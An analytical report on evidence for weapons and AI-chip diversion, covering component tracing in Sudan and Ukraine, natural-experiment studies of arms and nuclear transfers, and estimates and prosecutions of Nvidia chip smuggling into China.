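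United Nations panels of experts, which monitor arms embargoes for the Security Council, rely on similar evidence. TimesLIVE's *UN panel investigates UAE links to seized weapons in Darfur* (2025), a Reuters report, describes mortar rounds from a convoy bound for the Rapid Support Forces, the militia fighting Sudan's army. The rounds were marked with the same number as rounds Bulgaria had exported to the armed forces of the United Arab Emirates in 2019. Bulgaria said nobody had asked its permission to re-export them. The match makes the Emirati military the last documented lawful holder but does not show who sent the rounds to Darfur. The Emirates has denied arming the militia.

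Earlier panels had clear evidence that Sudan was moving weapons from Belarus, China and Russia into Darfur, despite assuring those suppliers that it would not. According to the Small Arms Survey, a research organisation in Geneva, all three kept exporting the same types of weapons to Sudan. Tracing weapons can therefore give a supplier the kind of knowledge that counted against van Anraat, even if it cannot connect an earlier shipment to a particular killing.

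### Foreign electronics in Russian weapons

Ukraine has applied this method to electronics on a larger scale. Its military intelligence service, HUR, publishes War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, a database that listed 6,107 components from 208 weapons on 30 September 2026. Each entry gives the component's markings, its manufacturer and, where a date code is legible, when it was made. In early August the database listed 5,816 components from 202 weapons, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*. The increase mostly reflects how many more wrecks Ukrainian specialists have examined, so it does not show that Russia imported more.

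Other Ukrainian totals count different things. The Prosecutor General's Office told reporters that it had identified more than 16,000 foreign components, with markings from over 30 countries, through inspections of strike sites and expert reports. President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026) reports 35,000 foreign components in weapons fired at Kyiv and its region over six months. By the same statement, Russia had fired about 6,360 drones and missiles, which makes fewer than six components each. But Ukraine's foreign minister counts more than 46 in a single Geran-4 drone, according to UNN's *Russia receives foreign components for the production of missiles and drones*. Unless most of the drones were simple decoys, the 35,000 must cover only some of the foreign parts in them.

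Each country's measured share of a weapon's parts also depends on which parts the analyst counts. HUR disclosed 140 components of the Iskander-M ballistic missile. American companies made 63 of them (45%), Swiss and Belarusian companies eight each, German and Taiwanese companies four each, and Chinese companies three. About a quarter were Russian (Censor.NET's *DIU revealed data on production of "Iskander-M"*). The Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO found an American share of 78%, but it counted only the missile's navigation microelectronics (B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin*). In the Geran-2 drone, 112 of 687 components came from 19 European companies (The Brussels Times' *Belgian and European tech uncovered in Russian drones*).

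"Origin" in the HUR database means the country where the manufacturer has its headquarters, but chips often ship from elsewhere. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) describes a microcontroller attributed to STMicroelectronics, a company based in Switzerland, that was assembled and tested in Malaysia, so there may never have been a Swiss export record for it.

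The microcontroller came from a Geran-4 that Ukraine shot down in August 2026. The wreck contained nearly 100 foreign components, of which 12 had readable production dates: seven from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. Those 12 were made too late to fit the Texas companies' defence that the parts were bought legally before the 2022 sanctions, but the defence could still hold for the parts without readable dates.

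A date code also doesn't show who sold the part. STMicroelectronics and the American company Vishay told Yurchenko that they had stopped doing business with Russia, but neither explained how the components got there. The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet, reports that the German chipmaker Infineon said a transistor with its mark in the same wreck was probably counterfeit. Harting, a German company whose connectors were found in a Russian ballistic missile, said that someone could have taken them out of civilian equipment such as computers. Infineon and Harting have an interest in these explanations, but investigators need the sales records to refute them.

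According to Albeu's *Investigation into Russian drones*, officials in Kyiv believe that components often pass through three or four stages of trade before reaching Russia, and prosecutors have sent 28 requests for legal assistance abroad to trace the routes. Ukraine does not allege that Western companies sell directly to Russia. In July the government also gave partner countries hundreds of serial numbers to check against manufacturers' records. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the president's sanctions commissioner, says that most sanctioned components arrive through Central Asia and the Middle East (Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine hands over hundreds of serial numbers of foreign components*). TechRadar cites investigations that found routes through Hong Kong, mainland China and Turkey. Both accounts may be right, and the components alone don't show which routes they took.

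A genuine component in a wreck is good evidence of who made it and, if it carries a date, of the earliest time it could have left the factory. Together with the wreck, it also proves who finally received it and how it was used, which is evidence that investigators of diverted AI chips usually lack. It doesn't prove intent at any stage of the trade, and it is weak evidence of what would have happened without that component, because Russia might have fitted another part. Vlasiuk says Russia has replaced some Western components with Chinese ones but cannot yet manage without foreign electronics. He also says components from one Dutch company disappeared from Shahed drones after Ukraine worked with investigators and manufacturers, and Russia still launched thousands of drones.

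TechRadar reports that HUR has shown diplomats an Nvidia Jetson Orin that it says came from a Russian cruise missile. The Jetson is a small computer for running AI on board robots and other machines. The larger chips at the centre of export disputes are used in data centres, so Ukrainian investigators are unlikely to find one in strike debris.

### Why buyers of weapons fight more wars

Governments that expect a war buy weapons for it, so comparing countries that import arms with countries that don't doesn't by itself isolate the effect of the imports. Statisticians call this selection, meaning that the groups being compared already differed before one of them received the treatment.

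The resulting error can be large. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries expect a war. Fifteen of those 20 buy arms, as do 20 of the other 80. Suppose also that 40% of the countries that expect war and 5% of the rest go to war, whether or not they buy arms. Seven of the 35 buyers then go to war, or 20%, compared with five of the 65 non-buyers, or about 8%. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that arms more than double the risk of war.

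If the researcher knew which governments expected war, the error would disappear, because among those governments the rate is 40% for buyers and non-buyers alike. Researchers therefore adjust for things they can measure, such as past conflicts, income and hostile neighbours, but they can't adjust for a secret intelligence assessment. Any omitted cause that makes both the purchase and the war more likely can be mistaken for an effect of the weapons.

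Rare outcomes are a separate difficulty. A dataset of 150 countries over 50 years has 7,500 rows, but if the outcome occurred only seven times, the estimate depends on those seven cases, and reclassifying one can change the result.

Researchers can avoid much of the selection problem with a natural experiment, in which something changes the supply of weapons for reasons unrelated to the recipients' plans. They compare the change in harm in places the new supply reached with the change over the same period in places it did not reach. The comparison fails if some other event affected only one group.

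### The end of the American assault-weapons ban

*Cross-Border Spillover* (2013), by Arindrajit Dube, Oeindrila Dube and Omar García-Ponce, studies what happened near the Mexican border after the US federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons with military features expired in September 2004. People in Texas, Arizona and New Mexico could then buy these guns again, but California kept its own ban. Mexican districts near the first three states therefore gained a nearby source of assault weapons, while districts near California did not. Mexican mayors and cartels had no say in the decision.

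The authors compared killings in Mexican municipalities within 100 miles of the border from 2002 to 2006. Killings rose about 60% more in municipalities at the crossings into Texas, Arizona and New Mexico than in those 100 miles away. The authors estimated roughly 240 additional deaths a year. Gun killings and gun seizures also increased, as one would expect if the weapons had crossed the border.

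The increase was concentrated in municipalities where elections had become competitive before 2004, especially those with heavy drug trafficking. The paper's explanation is that political competition had broken up informal arrangements between cartels and local officials. On this account, the extra guns were a cause of the killings but would have done less harm in a more stable place.

The main objection is that something other than the expiry may have affected the Texan side. The Gulf and Sinaloa cartels fought over Nuevo Laredo, across the border from Texas, in the same years. The effect remained after tests of other explanations, including changes in drug trafficking, border enforcement and local incomes. But the data cover only a few years before the expiry, a short period for showing that the two groups of districts would otherwise have followed the same trend.

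The study also could not identify individual guns, a gap that tracing partly fills. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that about 87% of the firearms that Mexico had seized and US officials had traced over five years came from the United States. That percentage excludes guns that Mexico never submitted for tracing, which may have come from elsewhere more often. Together, the trace data establish a large cross-border flow of guns, and the natural experiment suggests that an increase in that flow led to more deaths. Neither shows whether a particular victim would have lived if Congress had renewed the ban.

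### Nuclear assistance and the bomb

Nuclear technology transfers resemble AI transfers in that governments sell an item for civilian use and fear that the buyer will put it to military use. They are also the subject of the sharpest published argument about whether transfers cause misuse.

In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig examined countries from 1951 to 2000 and found that those that received what he called sensitive nuclear assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, after allowing for their wealth, industry and security threats. He defined such assistance as help with designing or building a weapon, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel.

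The mechanism is plausible because this kind of assistance removes the hardest technical steps. But only seven countries built a first nuclear weapon in those years: Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa and Pakistan. China had Soviet help, Israel had French help and Pakistan had Chinese help. Japan built a plutonium plant with French help and has never made a bomb. Selection is also a serious concern, since a government that has already decided to build a weapon has the strongest reason to seek help.

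Matthew Fuhrmann made a broader claim the same year in *Spreading Temptation*. He analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in it, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors increased the risk. He argued that a civilian programme makes a weapon look cheaper and more achievable, so leaders are more likely to pursue one when a threat appears. He supported this with the histories of India and South Africa.

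Kroenig, Christoph Bluth and other critics replied in *International Security* in 2010, and Fuhrmann answered them. Much of the dispute is about whether civilian agreements lead governments to seek weapons, or whether governments sign them because they already want that option. In addition, Fuhrmann's measure counts signed agreements, each of which may lead to a reactor, a few training visits or nothing. Most countries that received civilian help never tried to build a weapon, so even if that help does raise the risk, the risk in any one case would still be small.

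Later work has weakened the broad claim. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He argued that a power programme gives a country more technical capacity but also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly. Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) tested the variables used in earlier statistical studies and found that few held up when he changed the model or tried to predict cases outside the sample, as one would expect with so few events.

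Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied a different supplier, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). The agency inspects civilian nuclear sites but also gives member states technical aid, much of it for medicine and farming. Brown and Kaplow found that states receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes mining uranium and handling used fuel, were more likely to engage in weapons programmes.

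Aid from an international agency such as the IAEA removes one source of bias, because the agency isn't arming an ally against a shared enemy as a government might. But recipients still choose which projects to propose, and one with a secret weapons programme has good reason to propose fuel-cycle work. A request for such help may therefore be more a warning sign of a weapons programme than a cause of one. Inspectors can act on that sign, but it would not make the IAEA responsible for a weapon the government was going to build anyway.

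### Arms imports, war and repression

Studies of conventional arms face the same obstacle, though they have more events to work with. Countries that expect conflict may buy more weapons. Oliver Pamp and colleagues, in *The Build-Up of Coercive Capacities* (2018), tried to account for this by estimating arms imports and the outbreak of civil conflict together. They concluded that arms imports do not generally cause civil conflict but do make an outbreak more likely in countries already prone to it. Their method assumes that certain factors affect purchases without directly affecting conflict, and nobody can fully test that assumption.

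*Arming the Peace* (2020), by Patricia Sullivan, Leo Blanken and Ian Rice, found that arms transfers and military aid to governments emerging from civil war were associated with more abuse of their citizens. The paper argues that outside support lets leaders rely on force instead of bargaining with their opponents. But foreign patrons may also send more support to governments that face more unrest, and those governments would probably have been more repressive even without help.

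*Bases, Bullets, and Ballots* (2015), by Oeindrila Dube and Suresh Naidu, examines American military aid to Colombia. The aid went through the army's bases, so the study compares municipalities with and without a base as aid rose and fell. When aid increased by 1%, attacks by right-wing paramilitaries rose about 1.5% more in municipalities with bases. Guerrilla attacks showed no such difference. This suggests that the aid contributed to the paramilitary attacks, because a general worsening of the war would probably have raised both kinds of attack, and the paramilitaries were known to collude with the army.

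The United States might still have sent more aid because it expected paramilitary violence. To guard against this, Dube and Naidu also used changes in American military aid to countries outside Latin America, which follow the overall US budget and have little to do with events in a Colombian town. Their result is for aid in general, including training and equipment, so it cannot be attributed to any particular weapon. But it is among the better evidence that help to a lawful recipient, in this case an army, can increase violence by unlawful groups.

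### What AI chips and models lack

Perhaps a few dozen Chinese organisations can use thousands of advanced chips on a single model, and those most eager to train a leading model have the most reason to buy smuggled chips. Comparing buyers with non-buyers would therefore again suffer from selection bias, and the sample is too small to adjust for many differences between them. Buyers also hide their purchases, so a researcher may count some of them as non-buyers.

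Data on outcomes are even scarcer. Mexican authorities count killings, and historians know which countries built nuclear weapons, but no public record lists the missiles, intrusions or surveillance systems that diverted chips made possible. Researchers could instead count the models released or measure their performance, but neither would measure harm.

The major American restrictions have applied to all of China, so there is no unrestricted Chinese region or company to serve as a comparison. The November 2026 rule is more promising because it exempts companies with American parents, which would let researchers compare orders from exempt and non-exempt data centres in the same country before and after it took effect. This might show how far the rule reduced suspicious sales, but not what anyone did with the chips. Buyers may also have ordered early because they expected the rule, which would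 distort the comparison.

Open-weight models present the opposite problem, because they may have millions of users and nobody can list them. Some misuse, such as fraud, is common enough to study statistically. But developers release weights everywhere on the same day, and a later rise in fraud could come from a rival model, a hosted service or a new criminal method. Biological attacks are too rare to study statistically.

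Access to hosted models can change for some users and not others, as it did during the Commerce Department's eighteen-day restriction on two Anthropic models. Like the end of the assault-weapons ban, the restriction changed access without users choosing it, though it reduced access rather than expanding it. But a criminal who lost access could have switched to another company's model the same day, so even a well-designed study would have measured only the effect of losing one supplier among many.

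## How many restricted chips were diverted, and how that is estimated

Nobody keeps a count of smuggled chips, so every published total is an estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, and Epoch counts a newer B200 chip as about two and a half. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate starts from a list of alleged cases, and the strength of the evidence varies greatly between them.

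A guilty plea is the strongest evidence on the list, because a defendant who admits a crime faces prison for it, though the plea may cover only part of a scheme. An indictment is weaker because the defence has not yet answered the prosecutors' evidence, though a grand jury has found that evidence sufficient for a trial. Customs and procurement records usually come from people with no stake in a smuggling case, but they record shipments and contracts, and a smuggler may have falsified them. A supplier's count of its customer's machines includes only those in the rooms the customer let it see. Interviews with sellers are the weakest evidence of quantity, since a broker has an incentive to exaggerate his stock, but they are often the only evidence from inside China.

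Epoch's list of alleged diversions totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips, accounts for about 141,000 of them and Megaspeed for about 111,000. These two cases make up about nine-tenths of the total, and nobody has brought charges in one of them. Epoch attributes only one quantity to a plea deal, the 1,776 H100s that a company called Hao Global is believed to have got into China.

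### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder who sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. In the scheme alleged in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China and directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers in its own name. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1 allegedly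 prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user, and later showed inspectors dummy servers.

Press accounts often give the size of the scheme as $2.5 billion, which is what Company-1 paid Super Micro for servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have given a dollar figure for the servers that reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it was at least $510 million, or about a fifth of the purchases. They also allege in the indictment, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, that "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. If that is right, the total was above $1.25 billion, but prosecutors have not given an exact figure.

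The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) puts Company-1's purchases at 5% of Super Micro's revenue from 2024 to 2025. Prosecutors say the false records and dummy servers were meant to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff. By that account, Super Micro was both the source and a victim of the scheme, even though one of its founders allegedly ran it. Super Micro is not a defendant.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The March charges against him had not included obstruction. He made a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed.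 Prosecutors cannot use it to prove that Liaw joined, but they could call Sun to testify.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which could turn up documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld (2026), *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang had not appeared in court by October. The charges against both men and the two dollar amounts are unproven.

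The Super Micro case is the largest of several prosecutions. By mid-November the Justice Department had charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Singapore has charged five people and six companies over servers from a local firm, Aperia. Its latest charges concern 917 servers that two companies bought from Aperia in 41 transactions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips each, those servers would hold about 7,300 chips, roughly three-quarters of the 10,000 H100s on Epoch's list for Aperia. But prosecutors allege that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to Aperia's crimes, so a court could convict the buyers without deciding where the servers went.

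### Megaspeed and the stock balance

The investigation of Megaspeed began before the Super Micro charges but has produced less. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026).

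The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the agencies announced no charges and did not name the rules or items at issue. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List six days later, citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of chips (quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). That wording can apply to a company that has not diverted any chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

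The suspicion about quantity comes from a subtraction, which auditors would call a stock balance. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it recorded machines equivalent to some 86,000 processors. The difference is 50,000, or 37% of the imports. The subtraction measures diversion only if two further quantities are zero:

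missing = imported − found on site − lawfully moved elsewhere − stored where nobody looked

Neither quantity is public, and both could be large for ordinary reasons. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Megaspeed nhập ít nhất 4,6 tỷ USD thiết bị Nvidia*, a Vietnamese newspaper article, reports that Megaspeed completed most of the purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when exporters expected a new licence requirement for Southeast Asia. A company that buys a year's supply in a rush may keep servers in crates until its data halls are ready. Megaspeed may also have received more chips after the count, or resold some to another operator in the region, which would have broken no Malaysian permit rule before July 2025.

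The import figure may also be too high. It comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, so a server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could appear twice. More than half of the imported processors were Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200, and each Blackwell package contains two processor dies. If the import records counted dies and Nvidia counted packages, that difference would explain at least 34,000 of the missing 50,000. This is only a possibility, but comparing serial numbers would settle it quickly.

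Some evidence points towards diversion. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that Singaporean authorities suspect servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia went on to other destinations, contrary to the declarations. Malaysian customs officers are checking whether chips imported by Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix left the country. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said there is no evidence that they did. On 12 November Megaspeed announced that it had hired an American law firm to inventory its chips, but didn't disclose how many it owns. The inventory will be persuasive only if somebody outside the company can match each serial number to Nvidia's sales records.

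### Comparing purchases with power and space

To check capacity, investigators compare what a buyer ordered with the electricity, floor space and money it has. This needs less access than a stock balance. Prosecutors include such a check in the Super Micro indictment, alleging that Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" the servers it was buying.

Epoch takes the $2.5 billion to represent about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load and an eight-chip B200 server about 14, so the B200s would need about 70 megawatts and the other chips about 50, counting the rest as H100s. The total of 120 megawatts, before cooling, is roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes. A company cannot easily hide a supply of that size, because it needs a grid connection, transformers and a contract with a utility or a data-centre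 landlord.

By the same arithmetic, Megaspeed's missing 50,000 processors would need about 80 megawatts to run if they are mostly B200s, as Epoch assumes. If Megaspeed says they are running at another site, it should be able to produce a contract for that much power. If it says they are in a warehouse, they need no power, and only a physical search can check the claim.

The main weakness of the power check is that it doesn't show where the chips are. A shortfall in power is evidence that some chips were not running at the known sites, but they could be in storage, awaiting a new building, or running in rented space that investigators have missed. Nor does a large power supply prove that no chips were diverted. In the invented shipment of 1,000 chips, a data centre with enough power for all of them could still have sent 940 to Shenzhen.

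Financial evidence is harder to interpret. Megaspeed had about $6 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh, and then imported hardware worth more than 700 times as much. Somebody else must have paid for most of it, which might have been a buyer of smuggled chips in China or a Chinese tenant lawfully paying in advance for computing power. IBTimes Australia's *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia* cites a New York Times finding that nearly $2 billion of Megaspeed's chips were in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Such rental was generally lawful at the time, and Epoch excludes it from its smuggling total.

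### Epoch AI's model

Epoch's researchers estimate the number of diverted chips twice, once from chips that left lawful supply chains and once from the market that sells them in China. They use Monte Carlo simulation, which means they choose a range for each uncertain input, draw a random value from each range, compute the total, and repeat the draws and calculation many times to get a spread of totals.

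The report's supply-side estimate starts with the 282,000 H100-equivalents alleged to have been diverted, then discounts that figure. It puts the value of Super Micro servers that reached China at $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, and the number of Megaspeed chips between zero and 50,000. It also assumes that about 80% of what the accusers and reporters allege is accurate. It then scales the result up to account for undiscovered schemes, assuming that between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power has come to light, with a middle value of 25%, though a note in the same report gives the range as 10% to 60%.

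A simplified version, using midpoints in place of random draws, comes close to Epoch's results:

| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All alleged cases | 282,000 |
| After counting Super Micro at 75% and Megaspeed at 50% | 191,000 |
| After assuming 80% accuracy | 153,000 |
| If 80% of diversion has come to light | 191,000 |
| If 25% has | 612,000 |
| If 10% has | 1,530,000 |

Epoch's own supply-side estimate has a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Lowering only the detection rate, from 80% to 10%, moves the result of the simplified calculation across almost all of that interval. No other assumption affects the result nearly as much. At a detection rate of 25%, the result is about 430,000 if Megaspeed diverted nothing and about 790,000 if it diverted all 50,000 chips.

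Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch's choice of 25% draws on studies of tax evasion, about a quarter of which is detected, and corporate fraud, about a third of which is. Epoch argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for drugs, because catching one repeat smuggler also exposes the earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but it also suggests that larger schemes are easier to detect, since a scheme worth billions has more employees, invoices and inspections than a broker with thirty chips in his luggage. If investigators have found 80% of the volume moved by schemes as large as the two biggest cases but only 25% of the rest, the simplified calculation gives about 260,000, less than half the result with a single rate of 25%. But one undiscovered scheme of Super Micro's size would raise the total sharply.

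To estimate diversion from the market side, Epoch multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Most of the evidence comes from reporters. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores the next month and spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise and talk to journalists. However, a shop that claims to have chips may have none, and several brokers may offer the same batch.

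Epoch assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers operated in 2024 and that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,570 chips, which gives roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, and adjusting for buyers who bypass them raises the 2024 estimate to about 144,000. The estimate has a very wide range because the highest figure for sales per seller is nearly sixty times the lowest. Over both years, the market-side median is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

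The combined figure of 660,000 is an average of random draws from the two sides, with more weight on the supply side. Averaging narrows the interval because a draw that is too high on one side is often paired with a lower one on the other. This narrowing is justified only to the extent that the errors on the two sides are independent. Both sides rely partly on the same journalists, and five cases appear in both lists, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval. Epoch calls it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000, although its supply-side interval extends down to 180,000.

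### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, extended their work into 2025. Epoch sets the estimates side by side, using 136,000 for the CNAS median:

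| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three medians are closer together than their ranges suggest, but the estimates are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took its range for sales per seller and its 2024 range for the number of sellers from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical broker sells, the error affects all three estimates. Epoch's supply-side estimate is the main new evidence, and it depends on the detection rate.

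About half of the difference between Epoch's and ChinaTalk's estimates of smuggled computing power comes from the number of chips, and the rest from their type. Epoch assumes that B200s and similar chips made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. The Super Micro charges support Epoch's assumption, as does the Financial Times' reporting on the Chinese market, where the B200 was the most sought-after chip in mid-2025.

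### Contracts, customs records and Nvidia's objections

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched documents for restricted Nvidia chips instead of relying on court cases or interviews. In September 2026 it published evidence of three routes, two of which are described here (C4ADS, 2026). Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, inside larger contracts and through companies without the usual credentials. Trade data for 2023 to 2025 included 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

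These sums are much smaller than Epoch's estimate. The 50 shipments are worth about 0.5% of what Company-1 spent with Super Micro. C4ADS argues that its findings almost certainly understate the flow, since it counted only chips named in the available documents, and smugglers have no reason to name them. That is persuasive, but nobody can calculate from 56 chips how many others there were. The contracts are better evidence that the named institutions sought restricted chips than of how many they installed. A customs entry that names a chip can also be wrong, since traders choose the descriptions.

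The third route is Megaspeed, whose chain of owners may have ties to China, according to C4ADS. The company began as a subsidiary of a Chinese games firm, then passed to a British Virgin Islands entity that Alice Huang reportedly ran, and later to a Singaporean company owned by Tan Yong Pong. Official records name Tan as chief executive, yet American investigators interviewed Huang in that role in June 2025. In February 2026 Singapore barred her from re-entering for giving investigators inaccurate information about her position. Ownership matters because the licence requirement covers companies with a Chinese ultimate parent. If investigators proved that Megaspeed had such a parent, its purchases since November 2023 could be violations even if every chip were still in Malaysia.

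In March 2026, after the Super Micro charges and before the C4ADS report, an Nvidia spokesperson responded to reports of diversion in general. The spokesperson called diversion "a losing proposition across the board", because Nvidia does not service or support diverted systems, and described enforcement as rigorous and effective (Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*). The lack of support may well deter buyers who need thousands of chips to run reliably for years, but this argument does not rebut any particular count of diverted chips. Epoch also notes that smuggled chips may resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so some buyers are evidently willing to pay more for chips without support.

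Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told reporters in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. According to the indictment, servers worth at least $510 million had gone to China in the preceding weeks. Huang had dropped his claim by the time he testified to the Senate in December 2026.

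## Who holds the diverted chips and what they are used for

If Epoch's estimate is even roughly right, smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China, and nobody has published evidence of where most of them are. The holders that researchers can name are mostly public bodies, because Chinese universities, government agencies and even military units have to advertise many of their purchases. Private companies don't have to, so there is less evidence about them, even though they probably hold most of the chips, since they train China's most capable models.

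### Tenders, awards and deliveries

In June 2026, WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, published a study of purchases by China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Its announcement, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), describes more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), the records all relate to high-end chips and computing. In more than 500 cases, military units sought Nvidia chips by name or by technical specification.

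WireScreen chose the records by subject, so 500 out of 3,800 does not measure the American share of the military's computing power. Nobody outside China could calculate that share without knowing about the purchases that units keep secret.

The 500 also include chips that were not restricted at the time. Of the more than 540 records that name a specific chip, WireScreen counts 177 for Nvidia's A100, 70 for the A800, 58 for the H100 and 17 for the H800, so about two-fifths concern other models. The United States barred the A100 from China only in October 2022. The A800 was a slower version that Nvidia could lawfully sell there for about twelve months, and WireScreen places all 70 A800 records in that period. Some of these purchases could still have broken American rules, because buyers on the Entity List needed a licence anyway.

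A tender proves that a unit wanted a chip. An award, which names a supplier and a price, proves that the supplier promised to provide it. Proving delivery requires an acceptance record, a payment or a serial number, and proving use requires a record of the machine in operation, such as a log. According to the Times, WireScreen's records show that suppliers agreed to deliver, but not that they did. The study's author, John Costello, nevertheless told the newspaper that the records showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. That claim is too strong, though it is unlikely that every supplier failed to deliver over six years.

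The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which does research for the military's cyber force, could not complete some of its tenders after the 2022 and 2023 export controls and had to relist them in another form, so one unmet need can leave two records. Other purchases are easy to miss. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing that included four Nvidia workstations in a 2.56 million yuan contract for building work.

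The same article reports that in 2022 Sitonholy, a Chinese company that was then an Nvidia partner, won a 780,000 yuan contract to supply accelerators to a cyber unit in Guangdong. The records do not show whether it fulfilled the order. Two years later the US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy for acquiring American items to support the PLA's modernisation. The sanction makes it more likely that Sitonholy delivered the accelerators, but it reflects an official judgement about the company, not evidence about this contract.

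### Universities with military research

University procurement notices are sometimes stronger evidence than military tenders because they record completed purchases. Baptista reported for Reuters in March 2026 that four Chinese universities had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips over the previous year. Two of them, Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities that do much of China's defence research. Beihang's notice listed a workstation with four A100s, and Harbin's listed a system with eight. Neither purchase proves recent smuggling, since a dealer could have acquired the A100s before the ban.

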